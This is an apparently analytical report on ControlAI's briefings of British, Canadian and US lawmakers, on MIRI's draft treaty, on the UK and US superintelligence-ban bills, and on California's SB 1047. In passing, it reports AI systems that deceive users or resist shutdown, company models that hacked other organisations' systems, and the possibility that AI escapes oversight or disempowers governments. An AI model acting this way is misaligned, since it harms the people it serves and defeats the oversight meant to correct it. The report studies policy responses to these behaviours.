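ControlAI's staff had no contacts in the British Parliament when they began. They wrote to lawmakers to offer a briefing, and asked each one to sign a short statement. They then encouraged signatories to speak out and take parliamentary action, such as proposing an amendment. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez held between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, 126 with parliamentarians and 14 with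 their staff alone. MPs, who sit in the elected House of Commons, accounted for 42% of the briefings, members of the unelected House of Lords for 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures for 22%.

García Martínez gives every party the same message. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists being shut down, no engineer has programmed it to. She found that a politician's party mattered less than their background, such as having studied computing or having a child who works in technology. One parliamentarian stopped her halfway through and asked what a parliamentarian could do about the problem. Since then she has raised practical next steps earlier in the conversation.

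The British statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and that the UK should keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed it by February 2026, although some MPs and parliamentary staff had told ControlAI, when shown the text, that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". MIRI's advisers had also warned it against seeming weird, a worry that proved exaggerated, at least in Britain.

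But signing commits a politician to fairly little. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a politician can sign without sharing their view. The statement doesn't ask for a ban on superintelligence, which is ControlAI's aim, and a Labour MP who signs it is asking a Labour government to keep its promise. On its *Campaign Statement* page, ControlAI tells MPs and peers they can sign by sending "a quick email". The statement also gets some of its authority from warnings by the heads of AI companies, whom ControlAI wants to stop from building superintelligence.

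Supporters can have priorities of their own. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords. She fears that superintelligence could endanger humanity and wants the government to formally recognise it as a security threat. But her definition of success also includes "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities", a goal MIRI is unlikely to share because it means more money for building AI.

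### Checking the British figures

The fullest account of the results is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (June 2026), co-written by lgonza (a pseudonym), which compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. It reports that more than 160 meetings had produced 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. It also reports that about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after meeting ControlAI.

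A 48.5% success rate would have produced only about 78 of the 125 signatures, even if all 160 meetings had been with different, unpersuaded politicians. The rate leaves out anyone who signed by email or before their meeting began, which accounts for the other 47 or so supporters, more than a third of the total. Only 5 to 10 of these signatures came from the more than 10,000 emails that British subscribers sent to politicians through ControlAI's website, according to lgonza and the co-author. Colleagues or press coverage may have brought in the remaining 40 or so supporters, or they may have agreed with ControlAI already.

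García Martínez favours the first explanation. She says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, the number then grew steadily to 40 or 50, and after that supporters began introducing their colleagues. If so, counting only the people ControlAI persuaded in meetings understates its effect. But she also credits the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings) and the visible pace of AI development, both of which would have worried some politicians without any campaign.

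The dated counts suggest that growth in supporters later slowed. ControlAI (2025) announced its 90th supporter on 11 November 2025, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* reported more than 100 the following month. The next 25 or so took about five months, or roughly 60 a year, compared with 80 to 100 a year for the first hundred. In late July, Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125". The politicians who were easiest to persuade may have signed first, or ControlAI's staff may have moved on to drafting legislation.

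Even the 48.5% figure covers only people who agreed to a meeting. Andrea Miotti (2026), ControlAI's founder, says the group started by contacting all British lawmakers, but only about 59 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings (42%) were with MPs or their offices, and there are 650 MPs. The other MPs may be busier, less interested or hostile, and might respond quite differently to a briefing.

ControlAI also has no control group, so its conversion rate can't separate politicians whom the briefing persuaded from those who accepted the invitation because they were already worried. ControlAI could create a control group by inviting politicians in a random order and comparing what the early and late groups say in debates before the late group is briefed. Outsiders can't easily check the conversion rate, since MPs don't have to disclose their meetings. The signatures are easier to verify because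 ControlAI publishes supporters' names and photographs.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

Miotti counted 279 lawmakers briefed across all countries by March 2026. ControlAI later reported a total of more than 300. The figures for individual countries roughly add up to these totals, though they come from different dates in the first half of 2026.

| Country | Politicians briefed | Public supporters | Staff on this work |
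|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | More than 150 | 125 | About 3 |
| Canada | More than 120 | More than 30 | 1 |
| Germany | No separate figure | 1 listed | 1 |
| United States | 18 members of Congress, plus staff at more than 90 offices | No equivalent statement | About 1.2 |

Canada is the most impressive case. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators there in just over nine months, which is over a quarter of Parliament. Samuel Buteau, a former AI safety scientist at the Quebec institute Mila, leads the work and met 34 of the lawmakers in February 2026.

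The Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* also asks for more than the British one. It calls on Canada to negotiate an international agreement that would prohibit superintelligence and include checks on compliance. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* reports that more than 30 MPs and senators supported the campaign at its launch. One listed supporter, Martin Champoux, signed for all the MPs in his party, the Bloc Québécois, so it isn't obvious how to count him.

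The campaign had about one supporter for every four politicians briefed, well below the British rate. The stronger wording may have put some people off, or the campaign may have been too new. But these supporters asked for a ban, so their signatures are better evidence of support for ControlAI's aim than the larger British total is.

ControlAI's German campaign had barely started. The German version of the *Campaign Statement* lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and its English text still calls on Canada, not Germany, to negotiate the ban. In the United States, ControlAI had met 18 of the 535 members of Congress. Most of its contacts there were with staff, who often advise members closely but cannot commit them to anything. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti says ControlAI has since shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties.

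### The comparison with eight British campaigns

The June comparison is by two members of the Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI gave them much of the data about itself and had the chance to comment on a draft. They disclose this conflict of interest in the comparison and invite criticism.

lgonza and the co-author picked eight well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in method, size and political setting. Four concerned climate or the environment in Parliament: Zero Hour, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the Conservative Environment Network and the Net Zero Scrutiny Group, which opposed climate policies. The others were the People's Pledge for a referendum on the European Union, the international development charity Results UK, a Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge for local councillors, and Greenpeace's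 Climate Vote. The last two are poor comparisons because one recruited councillors and the other recruited voters.

For each campaign, the comparison lists how many people signed, how long that took, how many staff worked on Parliament, how demanding the request was, and what advantages the campaign had at launch. According to the comparison, ControlAI's campaign was among the fastest and among the most efficient in its use of staff, although it had no insiders, celebrities or established organisation behind it.

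ControlAI recruited MPs less than half as fast as the People's Pledge, which signed up 87 in about 12 months. ControlAI's overall rate was slightly higher, at 94 supporters a year (125 in 16 months), but its total includes peers and members of devolved legislatures. Its 93 Westminster supporters divide almost equally between the two Houses, so about 47 are MPs, or 35 a year. These rates count from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September. Over 20 months, ControlAI's rate falls to 75 supporters a year, including 28 MPs.

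The same calculation for the campaigns that recruited MPs on a similar scale, using the comparison's own dates and staff estimates, gives these results:

| Campaign | Supporters | Supporters per year | MPs per year | Staff working on Parliament | MPs per year for each of those staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 94 | 35 | 3 | 12 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
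| Zero Hour | 246 | 45 | 35 | 1–2 | 17–35 |
| Big Ask | 412 | 118 | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |

The last column understates ControlAI's efficiency because its three staff also spent time on peers and devolved members. If they spent 42% of their time on MPs, matching MPs' share of García Martínez's meetings, ControlAI recruited about 28 MPs a year for each full-time post, close to the best of the others. This gives reasonable support to the claim that ControlAI uses its staff efficiently. But it was among the fastest recruiters only if peers and devolved members count.

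ControlAI also had a harder subject to campaign on. Before it started, lgonza and the co-author could find only one sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, the American congressman Ted Lieu. The People's Pledge, by contrast, began with 61% of the public in favour of a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. The Big Ask asked MPs to sign an early day motion, which is little more than adding a name to a list. ControlAI recruited MPs as quickly as Zero Hour did, for a cause that hardly any politician had heard of, and that is an achievement.

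The comparison is less convincing about resources. It says the People's Pledge had substantially more than ControlAI, but its table lists four to six staff in total for the People's Pledge and nine to fifteen for ControlAI. Money isn't among the advantages it checks, although City AM names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as a ControlAI backer. The conclusion that more funding for ControlAI would be among the most cost-effective ways to prevent extinction goes well beyond the evidence. The comparison gives no budgets and doesn't measure ControlAI against other ways of reducing AI risk, such as technical research.

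The other campaigns also show how uncertain the later stages are. The Big Ask contributed to a climate law and the People's Pledge to the Brexit referendum, and both had public campaigns as well as lists of MPs. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's cross-party list is less vulnerable to one party's defeat, but the MPs on it could still lose their seats before Parliament votes on anything they signed.

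ControlAI can point to some results beyond signatures. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026, one about an international moratorium. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let the government shut down data centres in an AI emergency. In September he introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The drafting is much better evidence of ControlAI's influence than the debates. Critics point out that the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every working day.

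lgonza and the co-author argue that ControlAI must have been the main cause of British politicians speaking out, because politicians in other countries had not done so to the same degree. But Britain also hosted the first international AI safety summit in 2023, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters there. Canada provides stronger support for their argument. ControlAI started the same kind of work in a second parliament with one member of staff, and politicians there came out in support within about a year.

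### MIRI and PauseAI UK

Testimony is the best record of MIRI's contact with legislators. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) gave senators MIRI's usual warning of extinction and asked for an international coalition whose members would not build smarter-than-human AI until scientists agreed it was safe. But he also proposed smaller steps: a federal office that could license frontier AI development, compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities, clearer liability for developers, and a registry of advanced AI chips. So in 2023, at least, MIRI offered politicians moderate options while warning them bluntly about the danger.

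Members of Congress have told MIRI that Yudkowsky and Soares's book influenced them. Those private comments are weaker evidence than ControlAI's list, because a politician risks less by praising a book in private than by signing a public statement.

The Canadian hearings show how hard it is to divide credit between groups. Miotti says ControlAI's work led to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, and the witnesses included Bourgon as well as Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. If he is right, MIRI reached some lawmakers because of ControlAI. The Senate of Canada (2026) lists Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, as a witness before its transport and communications committee on 15 April, alongside a professor of cybersecurity law, but the list doesn't show who persuaded the committee to hold the hearing.

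PauseAI UK has a much smaller budget, about £100,000 a year. In August 2025 it published an open letter, signed by more than 60 British politicians, which accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. If the letter contributed to that decision, PauseAI UK changed a company's conduct, which matters more than collecting signatures. But the timing is only weak evidence that it did, because Google may have planned to give the institute early access anyway.

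PauseAI UK also proposed and helped organise a House of Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. It sent a memo to every MP beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. García Martínez lists MPs' calls that month for a ban, some made in debates, among the signs of ControlAI's progress. The two groups may therefore be taking credit for some of the same speeches, so adding up their achievements could count those speeches twice.

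### The companies' access to officials

Companies have much more contact with British ministers than campaigners do. lgonza and a co-author went through official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies. Of these, 314 were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, about five a week. ControlAI had roughly one ministerial meeting across the whole government, and none at that department.

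According to the comparison, industry had 8.7 meetings with the department for every one held by anyone else. That ratio implies about 36 non-industry meetings, but the same table elsewhere gives a total of 28, so it either contains a mistake or uses two different definitions. The imbalance is large either way. Google and Google DeepMind alone had 37 meetings there.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with ControlAI's briefings. ControlAI focused on MPs and peers outside the government, and nobody knows how often companies met the same people. The companies' meetings with ministers also covered many subjects, and a conversation with Google about building a data centre counts the same as one about losing control of AI, so the disclosures don't show how often ministers hear from the companies' safety researchers.

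American figures have a similar problem. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for four companies in 2024: 126 for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. ControlAI had the equivalent of about 1.2 people meeting congressional offices. But the companies also lobby on many subjects other than AI, including taxes and shipping. Amazon and Meta each had far more lobbyists than OpenAI, even though OpenAI's business is much more closely tied to frontier AI.

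The heads of AI companies can also reach a government's leader directly. ControlAI has briefed the British Prime Minister's office, but in 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, personally called Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and planned to call Altman. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the two men what they were finding in their own research and how worried they were. He then told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. He based this view on conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies.

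This is unusually direct evidence that politicians listen to insiders, because Burnham himself named the people who had informed him. His main message, that humans must always keep control of AI, closely resembles ControlAI's slogan about keeping humanity in control, but the phrase is too common to show where he got it. He called for international agreement on four safeguards, which included independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents but not a ban on superintelligence.

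## Bills to ban superintelligence

In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Campaigners had worked up to that demand over three and a half years, first in open letters and then in MIRI's draft international agreement.

### From a pause to a prohibition

The open letter that the Future of Life Institute organised in March 2023 called only for a pause. Elon Musk and the AI scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio were among the more than 1,000 people who signed it. The signatories asked AI companies to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No leading company paused, and Musk launched a new AI company, xAI, within months.

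Three years later, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office cited the campaign group's letter in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* to support a proposed moratorium on AI data centres. To make the same argument, the office also quoted two company heads, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who had both said they would favour slowing down if others did too.

The extinction statement of May 2023 was easier to sign because it proposed no policy. The head of an AI company could agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" without promising to do anything differently.

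The October 2025 statement was the first of the three texts to demand a prohibition. Its tens of thousands of signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. Miotti names signatories from across American politics: Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three were well connected, but they had left office and could not introduce a bill or vote for one.

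### How MIRI's agreement would work

The statement left open how anyone would enforce a prohibition. MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a detailed answer the following month. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, calls for the United States and China to lead a coalition of countries in halting progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. The two countries would be the first members of the agreement's executive council.

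The main restriction is on the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would start below the present frontier. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could keep using existing models because the limit covers only new training.

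Scher and colleagues think governments could verify this because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through supply records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, in person at first and later perhaps through tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

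If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take about two years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations, so it would be hard to break the ban with a hidden cluster of that size. But the same cluster would pass 10²² operations in about a week, so the 16-chip limit does much less to enforce the approval rule for medium-sized runs.

Limits on computation also become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research that advances frontier AI or would undermine the monitoring, and they point out that governments already restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. The research restrictions look like the hardest part to verify, because a researcher may need only a few chips to test a better algorithm, which is much harder to detect than the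 electricity use of a large data centre.

Scher and colleagues argue that the agreement has to cover everyone, because anyone left out would catch up. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, someone else would in a couple of years. The coalition would offer reluctant countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that still refused. Scher and colleagues expect pressure from the two superpowers to bring in nearly every country. That may be right, but it assumes that the hardest negotiation, between the United States and China, has already succeeded.

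They also accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI and some of the technology's benefits, would risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and could open some paths to authoritarian rule. They write that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and offer it as an end goal that governments could reach in stages. So far the draft has drawn attention, which is the first stage of influence.

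### The British bill

ControlAI instead proposed starting with a national ban that would oblige one government to seek a treaty. Some British politicians were already asking for something similar. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) urged the Labour government to use its promised AI bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked ministers about their plans for an international moratorium. He opened the debate by thanking ControlAI for its support, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), so the group had some part in at least one of the two Lords debates that month.

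ControlAI had also taken a full draft bill to the Prime Minister's office and invited lawmakers to introduce it. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill.

The draft behind it, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security by neutralising, evading or subverting the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't depend on how clever the system is, so a program that beats everyone at chess or predicts the shapes of proteins would remain legal. The drawback is that nobody can safely test whether a system could overpower an army.

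Much of the draft therefore deals with "precursors", things that regulators could observe earlier.

| Precursor | What it covers | What the draft would do |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, and anything else ministers add | Make large suppliers record who uses it and why |
| Skills | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, all without meaningful human direction | Make developers take precautions against improving these skills |
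| Accelerants | AI systems that carry out AI research with a good deal of autonomy | Ban the activity |

Anyone who intentionally worked toward superintelligence, recklessly ignored the risk of producing it, or deployed or operated such a system would commit an offence. Individuals could face life in prison, and companies a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. The same penalties would apply to automating AI research. A court that convicted someone of building superintelligence would normally have to order the models destroyed. The Home Secretary could suspend a developer's work on reasonable suspicion, or if a system's capabilities came close to endangering national security, even if the developer had broken no rule.

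A company could escape these restrictions by doing the work entirely outside the United Kingdom. The draft would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries at least twice a year to discuss it.

Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that Sobel told the Commons superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that his bill would force the government to confront the threat, and that AI safety must be part of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies.

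The proposal has been drafted as a bill, but Sobel introduced it by one of the easiest routes, the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that such private members' bills very rarely pass because they lack parliamentary time and government support. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on 13 November.

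Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported on the day of Sobel's speech that ministers would not back the ban but were "exploring" narrower action on national security risks. If they do act, the bill may have contributed, but a summer of AI incidents also gave them reason to.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use the G20 presidency to pursue a treaty. ControlAI published the letter. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026). They included members of the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties.

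The letter helps to show how committed ControlAI's supporters are. The statement that made ControlAI known in Parliament, which 93 members of the two Houses had signed by May, doesn't mention a ban. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about three-quarters of the statement's signatories were willing to ask for a ban once there was a bill to support. The share is lower if some were new supporters. Either way, more than 70 British legislators had now publicly backed a ban, which is much stronger evidence of stated support for ControlAI's goal than the original statement.

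### The American bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The definition of superintelligence changed in between. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the first version covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The 23 September press release, published in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains", so a system that only equalled people would not meet this test. The release adds a second test, which covers any AI capable of destroying or disempowering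 humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government".

Between those dates, the conservative site Townhall complained that the definition might cover familiar technologies that outperform people at narrow tasks. But the press release gives no reason for the change, and the sponsors may have made it for other reasons.

The American bill goes further than the British one in two ways. It would pause all development of "advanced" AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which developers would need federal approval to deploy such systems. It would also outlaw systems with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the ability to automate AI research. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which it compares to the punishment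 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which would require them to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

The bill has also become associated with a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. In their press release, the sponsors don't give a training threshold or say how powerful a system must be to count as advanced, so the figure is unconfirmed.

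AI companies unintentionally contributed to the case for the bill. Sanders's office cited incidents, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It also cited the companies' statements that they would pause if their technology became too hard to operate safely, and complained that none had acted on them.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course. Their support gave the campaign for a ban endorsements from people who build the systems, which outside groups cannot provide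 themselves.

The White House was hostile to a ban before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. On 22 September, the day before its introduction, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams points out that he seemed not to know the word's technical meaning, since he was proposing "super intelligence" as a better name for AI in general. Still, the remark makes it very hard to imagine him signing the bill. Vice President J.D. Vance sounded more open when he told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop." Miotti quotes this line as a sign of momentum, but it didn't commit Vance to supporting any law.

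The American bill has also been drafted, but it is unlikely to go further in this Congress. Republicans control both chambers, and members have struggled to agree on much weaker rules. Unfinished bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Who wrote the bills

ControlAI acknowledges that it wrote the British bill, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* credits the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg with helping. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported ControlAI's authorship on 7 September, the day before Sobel spoke in the Commons. Stan quotes the bill as prohibiting "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems", the same words that open ControlAI's draft. ControlAI had also worked with Sobel that spring on its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which already defined superintelligence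 in terms of national security and escape from human oversight.

Researchers look for this kind of evidence in process tracing, and it makes other explanations unlikely. Without ControlAI, Sobel might still have proposed a ban, but he would not have proposed this text.

ControlAI's part in the American bill is less clear. Townhall's *You Won't Believe Where Bernie Sanders’ Anti-AI Bill Was Actually Written* (2026) reproduces a post on X saying that ControlAI "wrote the U.K. bill and consulted on the U.S. one". The post attributes this to TIME's article on the two bills, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). A Turkish report that seems to follow TIME's, Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, also describes ControlAI as an adviser on the American bill. Both reports are second-hand, and consulting could mean anything from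 one phone call to pages of suggested text. Townhall's headline implies that somebody in London wrote the American bill, which the quotation doesn't support.

Both texts use the unusual term "precursor", treat hacking and automated AI research as precursors, and punish recklessness as well as intent. These similarities make it plausible that Sanders's staff took some ideas from ControlAI. But the Sanders–Casar bill would pause all advanced AI, while Miotti says the draft his group shared with congressional offices of both parties would let other AI development continue. If Sanders's staff did start from that draft, they changed one of its main features. Comparing the draft with the bill would show how much of it they kept.

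Townhall also repeats a claim that Jaan Tallinn, a funder of ControlAI, led an early investment round in Anthropic and attends its board meetings as an observer. Opponents can use the claim to portray the ban as the work of a rival's investor. But the ban would stop Anthropic as well as its competitors, so it is hard to see how he would profit.

### What can be traced to MIRI

MIRI published its agreement about ten months before the bills, early enough to influence them. The three texts differ a good deal, however.

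| | MIRI's draft agreement | British bill (ControlAI's draft) | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of superintelligence | Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks | Able to overcome the state's security forces or government | Better than humans across most domains, or able to disempower humanity |
| Limit on computing power | Ban above 10²⁴ operations | No fixed limit; ministers monitor suppliers | None confirmed |
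| AI research | Restricts research that advances frontier AI | Bans largely autonomous research by AI systems | Bans systems able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research |
| Other countries | Incentives, then sanctions | Duty to seek a treaty that includes ways to draw in outsiders | Agreements and export controls |
| Stage of influence | Attention | Bill text | Bill text |

The closest resemblance is between MIRI's draft and the British bill. Both provide for "challenge inspections", protect or rely on whistleblowers, and would pressure countries that stay out of a treaty. But these are ordinary arms-control tools, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had challenge inspections decades ago. ControlAI also had its own plan to draw on, *A Narrow Path*, which Townhall's source identifies as the model for both bills.

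MIRI's most distinctive proposals were the 10²⁴ limit, the cap of 16 chips and the council led by the United States and China. Neither ControlAI's draft nor Sanders's description of his bill includes any of them, so nothing in the wording of either bill can be credited to MIRI.

MIRI may still have mattered earlier, by making a ban thinkable, but it hasn't said whether Sanders or Casar was among the members of Congress whom Yudkowsky and Soares's book influenced. ControlAI and MIRI agree about the limits of a national law. Mynet quotes Miotti as saying that a national law doesn't solve the problem of superintelligence being built abroad, and that only agreements between countries can.

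### Whether the bans would catch today's AI

Critics of the American bill say it would outlaw AI that companies already have. Del Schlangen made this argument in the libertarian magazine Reason in November, based on the sponsors' own words. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait, defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. The listed traits include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the capacity to hack into computers by getting round restrictions. In the press release announcing the bill, the sponsors said that today's models can do both, and if they are right, the bill would ban those models.

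Schlangen adds that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. The word "possess" strengthens his objection because it could apply to customers who run a copy of a model but did not help develop it.

The sponsors seem to intend much of this. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities short of superintelligence, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans. The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that some existing models could survive in a weaker form. So Schlangen is right about how far the bill reaches. His headline complaint is that it would punish today's AI for what tomorrow's might do, but the sponsors chose that restriction as a precaution. They haven't explained how a company would know which of its current systems were legal.

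Miotti's closest statement to a reply came two months before Schlangen's article, when he wrote that a ban on superintelligence "is not about AI in general", which he considers vital for defence, science and the economy. That fits ControlAI's definition of superintelligence, but it fits the group's rules on precursors less well. Under the British draft, a court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence whenever a developer's work materially improved one of the four listed skills. A security firm that trained a model to find weaknesses in its clients' networks without human direction could trigger this presumption, even if the model was useless at everything else. Existing models would be less likely to trigger it, because the draft targets improvements in a skill rather than the skill itself.

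The British draft has a narrower ban on automated research. It would ban an AI system from shaping the goals or methods of AI research only if no person had approved them before each main stage. A company could comply by keeping people in charge of those decisions, even if its models wrote most of the code. As Schlangen describes it, the American wording has no such exception, and "greatly accelerate" could cover any model that makes human researchers much faster. Schlangen cites an estimate by METR, published in November, that Anthropic's models were already improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because the company used AI in its own research.

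MIRI's approach would avoid part of this difficulty, because a company can check the number of operations before it starts training, and existing models would stay legal. But the number of operations is a crude measure of danger, since a limit based on it would stop a large, harmless model and allow a smaller one that was good at hacking.

In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" for the next Congress to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He said it might win some Republican votes. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to his existing bill. According to Schlangen, that bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it.

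## Laws that passed or failed: who shaped the text

No ban on superintelligence has become law, but legislatures have passed milder rules. Letters, drafts and dated amendments from California's two attempts show who asked for which change. The outside groups behind those bills want to regulate AI development rather than halt it, and they had to bargain over the wording with the companies the bills would cover.

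### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The year before, he had attended salons where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a blogger's history of the bill, credits three co-sponsors with much of the bill's detail and support. In California, co-sponsors are outside groups that help write and promote a bill. These three were the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, none of which builds AI.

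*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the bill as it stood in June. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A developer would have to write a safety plan giving "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe, be able to shut the model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, pass an outside audit. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would oversee these rules. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

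Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if legislators made all the changes listed in its letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly's appropriations committee. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, yet the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It therefore wanted companies to write their own safety plans. Before any catastrophe, the state would punish a company only for having no plan, failing to follow it, lying about it or creating an imminent danger. If a catastrophe happened and a poor plan had contributed to it, the company would share liability.

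Anthropic called this approach deterrence. It has an obvious limit, since no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

Wicks's committee passed the bill on 15 August with substantial amendments. The table compares nine of Anthropic's requests with those amendments and with SB 53, the successor that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025.

| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August amendments | SB 53 as passed |
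|---|---|---|
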